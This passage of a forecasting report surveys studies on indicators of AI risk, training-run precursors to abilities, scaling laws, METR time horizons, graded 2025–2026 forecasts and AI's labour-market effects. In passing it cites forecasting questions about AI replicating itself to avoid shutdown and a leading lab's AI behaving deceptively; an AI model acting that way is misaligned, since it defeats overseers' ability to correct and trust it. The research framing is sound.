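The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and none of the questions scored above 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews scored, on average, nine times as high as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

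The comparison favors the interview questions because most of them had scored well in the one-minute round, while the platform questions were chosen by popularity. McCaslin and colleagues also included two interview questions drawn at random from those that had scored poorly. The superforecasters rated these at 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the platform questions. The study therefore supports interviewing experts and then screening the resulting questions, but it is weaker evidence for interviews alone.

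A single rater can also determine a score. The question about people losing access to money and votes scored 3.55% mainly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers produced a rating of 25% of the maximum, while the other seven raters averaged about 0.5%. The top question also ranked first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the plain average because an extreme answer among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. But they found no statistically significant difference between any two questions, so the ranking is very uncertain.

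The experts expected to learn more from questions that resolve later, which leave less time to use the answers. Questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum informativeness, and those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% (p = 0.043).

Seven superforecasters then forecast the probability of extinction under all sixteen combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average probability would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four events occurred and fall to about 0.3 times its current level if none did. Multiplying the average increases they had given for each event separately would produce a factor of about 1,400, which would raise the starting probability of 0.94% above 100%. A few extreme answers inflate the separate averages, and the four events also provide some of the same evidence, so anyone planning to use several indicators should ask forecasters about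 combinations directly.

### Indicators that would narrow a disagreement

An indicator can also help show which side of a dispute is closer to the truth. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Neither side persuaded the other. The worried group's median forecast went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

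One of the best questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one worried participant and one skeptic, the answer should narrow the gap between them by 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5, or about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this measure the "value of discrimination". It compares the pair's present disagreement with their average disagreement after learning the answer, weighting each possible answer by a compromise between the probabilities the two people gave it.

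Such scores are small for a mathematical reason. If two people agree on how likely an indicator is, neither expects their own forecast to move on average, so they can't expect the gap between them to shrink. They can expect it to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

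METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a later survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, illustrates this. Respondents estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up threefold. This meant that effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

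This test would settle most of the disagreement only if AI passed. Suppose both groups gave AI a 20% chance of passing, and treat each group's medians as one person's forecasts. If AI failed, the experts would stay at about 19.9% and the superforecasters would drop to 5.5%, widening the gap to 14.4 points. The expected gap is therefore 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 14.4 = 12 points, the same as before the test.

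Some widely watched benchmarks have little value of information. In the same survey, both groups said they would learn little if AI exceeded human performance on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. Suppose someone with a forecast of 20% is 95% sure that AI will reach a certain score, and would lower the forecast to 5% if it didn't. Reaching the score would raise the forecast only to 20.8%. Missing it would change the forecast much more, but is so unlikely that the indicator reduces the expected Brier score by just 0.7%. A forecaster can often improve such an indicator by raising the threshold until the result is in doubt.

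A threefold acceleration would not have settled the argument about what AI will do to society either. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed the acceleration, so the gap remained. Rosenberg and colleagues had found a similar disagreement about the longer term. Both of their groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics, and no observation due by 2030 can resolve much of that disagreement.

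### Expected and actual informativeness

Value of information depends entirely on the rater's own probabilities. Someone who is wrongly convinced that an indicator is decisive will give it a high score. In the 25% example, the forecaster expects the indicator to reduce the Brier score by 0.0088. If the indicator actually has no connection with catastrophe and 25% is the right base rate, following it will increase the score by the same 0.0088. More generally, if the true effect on the probability is a fraction f of what the forecaster believes,

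change in expected Brier score = 0.0088 × (1 − 2f).

The updates help only if the real effect is more than half as large as the forecaster thinks. Updates half the size would be safer, because they help whenever the real effect is more than a quarter as large as the forecaster thinks.

There is little evidence on whether people estimate these effects well. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give logically consistent conditional forecasts. The ratings were also unstable. For the questions due by 2030, scores from the one-minute round had a correlation of only 0.03 with the same people's scores about two months later (95% interval −0.25 to 0.31). The superforecaster who gave the 25% rating had rated the same question 1.8% in the first round. Some of the difference must come from thinking longer, and the wording of one question changed. But scores that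 agree this poorly contain very little stable information about the questions. For the questions due by 2050, the correlation was 0.99, probably because one extreme rating of the top question appeared in both rounds.

People also find it hard to guess what others will consider informative. To choose questions for the experts, McCaslin and colleagues relied partly on five colleagues and collaborators who knew the worried experts' views well. For the 2030 questions, this group's ratings had a strong negative correlation with the ratings the experts later gave.

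With language models, researchers can compare predicted and actual influences on a forecast much more often. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models in advance which factual questions their forecasts would disagree on. They then generated many forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events and extracted the questions on which the forecasts did disagree. The two lists matched less often than lists shuffled at random. For one basketball game, a model predicted disagreement about free-throw shooting, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. The study concerns models, and it measured which considerations vary between forecasts, not which ones are accurate. The result is still a reason to check stated influences against behavior, which nobody has yet done for the forecasts of extinction.

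Prediction markets offer another check, because their prices show how far beliefs move when news arrives. For each of 293 questions on Polymarket, Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose an indicator that would resolve within a given 30-day window. They scored each indicator by the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before it resolved and in the 24 hours after. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random would have scored 0.007, since prices move anyway, and choosing the best moment in hindsight 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Opus's indicators did contain some information about outcomes. When Dai and colleagues told other models how these indicators had resolved, the Brier score of those models' forecasts improved from 0.198 to 0.176, or by 11%.

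They don't report a value of information for any single indicator, because only one of its two possible results happens. Someone watching the forecaster in the 25% example would see an update of either 0.178 or 0.008 bits, but the indicator's value is 0.042 bits. Averaging over many indicators solves this, but it rates the source of the indicators instead of each one.

The exact wording of an indicator also made a large difference in the market data. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. A model proposed watching for police to identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when they did. Another model also required the suspect to be charged. That happened four days later, when traders already knew about the arrest, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits. An indicator should resolve when the news arrives,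 because criteria that require official confirmation can miss most of the information.

### What near-term results can show about long-run forecasts

If people who forecast the next few years accurately also tended to agree about 2100, that would be a reason to trust their long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in a tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had since resolved.

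Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Averaged over four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat two simple reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that continued the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

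The experts, who were more worried about AI than the other group, also forecast the AI benchmarks better. They gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the other group did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If the results all came from the same unexpectedly fast progress, they should count as roughly one result, which would favor the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. The second figure is more plausible, but it applies to benchmark forecasts, and accuracy on those may be weak evidence of accuracy about the risk of extinction.

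Individual participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run forecasts to trust. With 169 people, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link is unlikely unless the accuracy scores were mostly luck. That is possible because all the participants forecast the same 38 outcomes, so a few surprises could raise or lower the scores of everyone who held a similar view.

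More questions from the tournament and from both of the institute's other studies are due to resolve in 2030. The first test then will be whether the indicators occurred as often as people predicted. This may not separate the two sides well, because their totals are close. For six of the interview questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' average probabilities imply that 1.9 will come true and the experts' imply 2.4. Some individual questions could separate them better. For example, the experts gave a 66% chance that developers or specialists will conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading laboratory's AI behaved deceptively, while the superforecasters gave 32%.

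The second test will be whether people change their forecasts by the amounts they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying the participants again once the results are in, but by then many other events will also have influenced them. Two of the seven superforecasters who rated the combinations had already raised their forecasts of extinction less than a year after the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Comparing forecasts made shortly before and shortly after each question resolves, as Dai and colleagues did with market prices, would isolate the effect of the answer much better.

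Neither test can show that the updates were justified, because the outcome won't be known until 2100. To learn whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, researchers need questions that resolve sooner. They could collect a few hundred pairs of questions, each with an indicator due in three months and an outcome due in a year, and record every conditional forecast in advance. If the conditional forecasts were calibrated and more accurate than forecasts made without the indicator, that would be direct evidence that people can judge how informative an indicator is. McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying their method in fields where important questions resolve sooner, and the institute has already run a version of it on baseball games.

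## What early signals have shown about AI capability milestones

AI systems have passed many milestones, so researchers can check some early signals against what happened next. The most accurate signals appear while a single model is training, shortly before the ability they predict. Signals that appear much earlier have fewer comparable cases, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Within a training run

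A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its average error, called the loss, usually falls smoothly, but some abilities appear suddenly. One of them is induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Adeyemi" once, a model with induction will predict "Adeyemi" after the next "Mrs". Induction first requires a component called a previous-token head, which gives each position in the text information about the token before it.

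In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether this component's formation predicts when induction will appear. Howe trained 30 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with identical settings but different random starting points. Another 15 models could not learn induction, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The forecasting rule raised an alarm once a score for the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold.

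Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs set off alarms in almost the same order in which they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). Alarms preceded induction by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training that induction required. None of the 15 blocked runs set off an alarm.

A rule based on the loss had the same rank correlation, 0.977, but its median lead time was 50 steps, and in some runs it fired after induction had appeared. Howe had planned to compare the rules on rank correlation alone and says this was a mistake. A signal that fires during the event can rank the runs as accurately as one that fires long before it, so a report on an early signal should give both the correlation and the lead time.

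A published equation predicts the timing of induction from the training settings, which were identical across runs, so the reference forecast is the same for every run. A forecast of step 6,525 for each would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. After an alarm, Howe could forecast induction to within about 150 steps, and the resulting range contained the actual step in all 15 runs held back for testing. This is a large improvement, although the runs were fairly similar to begin with.

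Howe then tried to break the rule with a second artificial language, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Training now favored forming the previous-token head whether or not a model could learn induction, and the rule raised false alarms in all ten blocked runs. A combined rule, which also required slight signs of copying at the same evaluation, had no false alarms in ten blocked runs in either language. For the ten runs that did learn induction in the second language, it perfectly ranked the dates on which they learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early signs of copying had not predicted timing in the first language (a correlation of −0.03), so this is another case where a signal with little value alone improves a combination.

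With no false alarms in 20 blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The lead in steps was also less stable than it first appeared. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between alarm and induction 2.3 times as long. The alarm's relative position stayed roughly constant across 80 runs, at about 84% of the time to induction. If an alarm came on day 50 of a training run, the range Howe derived from this pattern would put induction between about day 56 and day 68. Howe found the pattern after seeing the data but then confirmed it in all five runs of a new test.

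These results cover one ability, in two-layer networks, with a precursor that researchers already understood. Publicly released models of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) show the same order of events, but only coarsely. In the OLMo-2 family, for example, the snapshot at 1 billion tokens of training has the previous-token head but not induction, and the next available snapshot, at 21 billion tokens, has both. For most abilities that people worry about, nobody has identified a precursor. Companies also train their largest models one at a time and don't have blocked versions on which to measure false alarms.

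Howe's experiments on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training examples, give further reason for caution. One forecasting rule gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps with few false alarms, but the warning time disappeared when Howe changed how the networks were trained. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own interventions in the training.

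### From small models to large ones

Developers train small models to decide how to build a large one. If results carry over from one size to the other, the small models provide an early signal of the large model's performance, with a lead time equal to the time it takes to train the large model. Research on emergent abilities in 2022 found benchmarks on which models score no better than chance until they are quite large. On such a benchmark, small models show no gains that a forecaster could extrapolate.

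Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked which benchmark results carry over from small models to large ones. They used models trained on 25 collections of text and compared every pair of collections. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the collection that produces the better small model also produces the better large model. The small models had between 60 million and 750 million parameters, and the large ones had 1 billion.

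Guessing gives a decision accuracy of 50%. If small-model and large-model scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which makes it possible to compare decision accuracy with the other measures in this report:

| Decision accuracy | Correlation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
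| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

A benchmark that gets 60% of these decisions right is therefore a weak indicator, but it would still be of some use to a developer who makes many such decisions.

Heineman and colleagues found that differences in signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the differences in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is how much one model's score varies over the last few snapshots of its training, relative to its average. Neither correlated much with decision accuracy on its own, since some benchmarks have little noise but scores that are too close together, while others spread the models out but fluctuate too much. The 63% figure describes how well the ratio identifies good benchmarks, not how well small models predict large ones.

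They also predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters from a series of smaller models. Across 30 tasks, the noise in the large model's score explained 43% of the variation in the size of the prediction error, though with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 67%. Still, both measures take little computation, and forecasters can use them to discard bad benchmarks in advance. Three changes each made the small models more informative: averaging a model's scores over several snapshots from late in training, dropping the noisiest parts of a test, and replacing pass-or-fail marks with a finer measure.

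Small models can also mislead because nobody has tuned them properly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as models grow:

loss = floor + A/(parameters)ᵃ + B/(training data)ᵇ.

Other researchers had concluded that such laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues found them in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after trying many training settings at each size. With 4 settings per size no law was visible, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

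Good settings are rarer for small models. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Four random tries would have a 28% chance of including a good setting at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. The extra search at the smaller size takes relatively little compute, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

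Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far beyond its data. As models grow, the terms with A and B shrink and the forecast depends increasingly on the floor, which is hard to estimate from small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two network designs that differ in where they place a step called normalization. The design that is now standard did better at every size tested. Extrapolating to much larger sizes favored the other design if each had its own estimated floor, but not if they shared one, and the results from small models weren't enough to tell which assumption was right.

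Predicting a model's loss is also different from predicting its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. Their earlier work found that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Developers change their training data between model generations, so someone outside a company can't infer next year's abilities from a scaling law. The direct comparison of benchmark scores that Heineman and colleagues studied is the better guide for choosing training data.

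### Across research fields

A forecaster who wants several years' notice might look for small research topics that are about to become important. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can find them. The researchers started with 25 AI topics that were well established in 2024, such as large language models and machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data). For each topic, they searched the literature from 2019 to 2023 for narrower research directions that started small, grew, and became still more common in 2024. Automatic filters passed 125 candidates, and two of the researchers confirmed 66 of them, including retrieval-augmented language models.

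Seven AI systems then had to name the early directions for each topic using only evidence from before 2024. The best system's F1 score was 10.1%. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true signals found:

F1 = 2 × matches / (predictions + true signals).

This result is poor, but less so than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues asked for at least ten predictions each time when there were on average only 2.2 true signals to find. A system that found every signal would have scored about 36%, unless several of its predictions matched the same signal. On a more lenient measure, the share of true signals that appeared among a system's ten most confident predictions, the best result was 18.5%.

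Many of the predictions marked wrong may also have been reasonable. When two people judged a sample of 100 without seeing the official answers, one found 57 plausible and the other 49. But some of the models were trained on text written after 2023, so memorized information about how the topics developed may have raised their scores.

Even a much better score would not show that a system can forecast, because the exercise starts from known successes. Suppose a system names 18.5% of the directions that later succeed. If it also names 2% of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is about 9 and its choices are valuable, but if it names 18.5% of those that fail, the ratio is 1 and its choices are useless. BackTrend can't distinguish these cases because its filters removed any direction that grew until 2023 and then stalled, leaving no failures on which to count false alarms. The systems also had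 information on which topics had succeeded, the main thing a forecaster in 2023 would have wanted to find out.

Zhou and colleagues worked backward because a forward test would take years. A compromise would be to list every direction that showed the early growth pattern at the end of 2023 and count how many kept growing. Khanbayov and Kurban's study of fast-growing research topics could report a false-alarm rate because it included topics that didn't take off.

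### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of AI progress over several years is the time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work on its own, and that an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on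 a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. The earlier rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and the later rate multiplies it by 10.

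The trend is much clearer than any single measurement. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. The measurements are weakest for long tasks, because paying people to spend days on each one is expensive. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

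METR has since added longer tasks, which solves one problem but makes old and new figures harder to compare. The best model in late 2025 had a horizon of about 5 hours on the earlier tasks. Growth from 5 to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling time of about five months rather than 3.6. The difference may come from the change of tasks or from errors in individual measurements, so forecasters should treat the doubling time as uncertain.

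### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, forecast a set of AI measures for the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, graded the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
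| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

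On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30 points, and the skill score relative to that baseline is 0.88. A forecast that continued the existing trend would have been a fairer baseline. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters missed on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate its trend. Zhu's analysis found that the benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together, so five good forecasts may reflect little more than one good guess about the overall pace of progress.

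The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Outdated data explain part of the error on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI numbers from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Even someone who had the right figure and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

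The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. For the three questions that could be resolved, the median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on each question would have scored.

As in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy was only weakly related to their long-run views. Those who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

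*I underestimated AI capabilities again* concluded that a January forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 had been too low. The forecast had a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40, and about a month later Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. But METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original median, though it came from different tasks and the year had some weeks left. If the horizon had grown steadily from 5 hours to 24 over the year, it would have been about 7 hours when Opus 4.6 appeared, which is inside the measurement's interval of 5 to 66. The measurement was therefore weak evidence against the forecast and justified only a small update.

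Another post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their computing budget. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months means growth was still tenfold a year in November. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

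Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

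In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" within a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had reached it. OpenAI defines such a system as one that works on clearly specified research problems assigned by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. In October, by the company's own figures, its agents completed about 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both statements can be true because the definition doesn't include a success rate, which a forecasting question based on such a goal would need to specify.

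### Coding scores and productivity

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most work lacks. Companies have now published enough data on their own research to show how much this matters. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finish real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
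|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, about seven to fourteen times as long. The success of OpenAI's agents also depended heavily on the kind of work: they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

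Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own researchers already know the code and may need far less time for the same task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites earlier estimates of up to a tenfold difference but argues that the real gap is larger. Naam calculates task lengths at an 80% success rate of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so extrapolation error could explain part of the difference.

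Naam also argues that the gap is growing quickly. OpenAI's figures suggest that it is growing more slowly near 50% success. In March, success rates fell from 23% to 13% when task length doubled. If the same relationship held for shorter tasks, agents in March would have succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting about one hour. By October they reached that rate on tasks of about three hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.6 months. This is slower than METR's 3.6 months but much faster than the seven months of the earlier trend. At least at this success rate, a forecaster could reasonably use the time horizon's growth as a guide to growth in agents' ability to do real work, while heavily discounting its level.

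The length of tasks AI can complete is still not a measure of productivity. In METR's study of Anthropic, different measures gave very different results. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company's index of model capability was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published version, so outsiders can't check that estimate.

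METR has also directly compared the costs of AI and human work. In a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible, human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, tried to improve on the record from March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the budget below which an AI model was better value than a person ranged from nothing to $3,300. The best model, Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster. METR published these results in July, and stronger models have appeared since.

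AI models seem to have improved less at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks. Coding scores may overstate progress in other kinds of work, so forecasters should look for measurements of that work.

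### Forecasting a 160-hour time horizon

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a public model will first have a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, on METR's tasks. The reference forecast continues the trend from 27 hours in November 2026:

months needed = 3.6 × log₂(160/27) = 3.6 × 2.57 = 9.2,

which gives a date in late August 2027. Assume that the date is uncertain by a standard deviation of four months and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

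The forecaster also has a signal that has a correlation of 0.3 with earlier arrival, and its latest reading is one standard deviation above average. The signal moves the expected date forward by

0.3 × 1 × 4 months = 1.2 months,

to about 20 July. The remaining standard deviation is 4 × √(1 − 0.3²), or 3.8 months, so the forecast is almost as uncertain as before. The probabilities for particular deadlines change more noticeably:

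| Arrival within | Trend only | Trend and signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21% | 30% |
| 9 months | 48% | 60% |
| 12 months | 75% | 85% |

The choice of trend matters more than the signal. The change from 5 to 27 hours implies a doubling time of five months, which would put the milestone 12.8 months away. The older doubling time of seven months would put it 18 months away. An error in the starting point has a similar effect. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the milestone comes 3.6 months later. A standard deviation of four months is therefore probably too small. Doubling it to eight would also double the effect of the signal, to 2.4 months, because the same correlation moves a less certain forecast further.

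The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption, and it has to be a correlation with milestones arriving earlier than the trend predicts. By the break-even formula, a forecaster would need at least eleven independent past cases before a signal of this strength improved forecasts on average. Naam describes the 80% time horizon rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, which is about a dozen doublings. Even if each doubling counted as a milestone, there would barely be enough cases, and successive doublings are not independent. It would be sensible to use half the estimated correlation as a precaution, and so move the date by 0.6 months.

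Finally, the forecaster has to decide what will count as reaching 160 hours. METR doesn't test every model, and a reliable measurement would need many tasks that take people several weeks. If those tasks don't exist by August 2027, a model could reach the milestone without anyone being able to confirm it. The question should include an alternative criterion, such as a 50% success rate on a fixed set of projects whose human completion times researchers have already measured.

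## What early signals have shown about jobs and the economy

AI affects jobs through firms' adoption of it, their demand for labor and their hiring decisions, and AI capability predicts each of these steps less well than the one before.

### From capability to use to employment

Suppose capability influences use, use influences the demand for labor, and the demand for labor influences employment. If each quantity depends only on the one before it and on independent chance, and all the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations in between:

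r = r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

With three correlations of 0.5, capability and employment correlate at 0.125 and share 1.6% of their variance. A forecaster who measures something closer to the outcome does better:

| Measured quantity | Correlation with employment | Explained variance | Independent cases to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.125 | 1.6% | 63 |
| Use | 0.25 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Demand for labor | 0.5 | 25% | 3 |

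The stronger signals also arrive later, so they give less warning.

People use language models for far fewer tasks than the models could speed up. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report published by Anthropic, estimates that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic's model Claude currently covers 33%, though total coverage must be higher because people also use other companies' models. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks slow adoption. For example, a language model could help authorize drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone use Claude for this.

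A forecaster can also infer little about the demand for labor from how many firms use AI. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms had seen limited gains but expected larger ones over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

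AI can lower employment by replacing workers, or raise it by making workers more productive and so increasing demand for them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) from DG Trésor, part of the French Treasury. If AI reduced employment in half of all occupations and raised it equally in the other half, the correlation between AI use and employment could be zero even though AI affected every occupation. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect. DG Trésor concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

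The multiplication rule also fails when something outside the chain affects both ends. Software firms adopt AI early, and they also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. An occupation's AI use could therefore correlate with job losses that AI did not cause. Most disputes about the evidence since 2022 concern outside causes like this.

### Two scores checked against five years of employment

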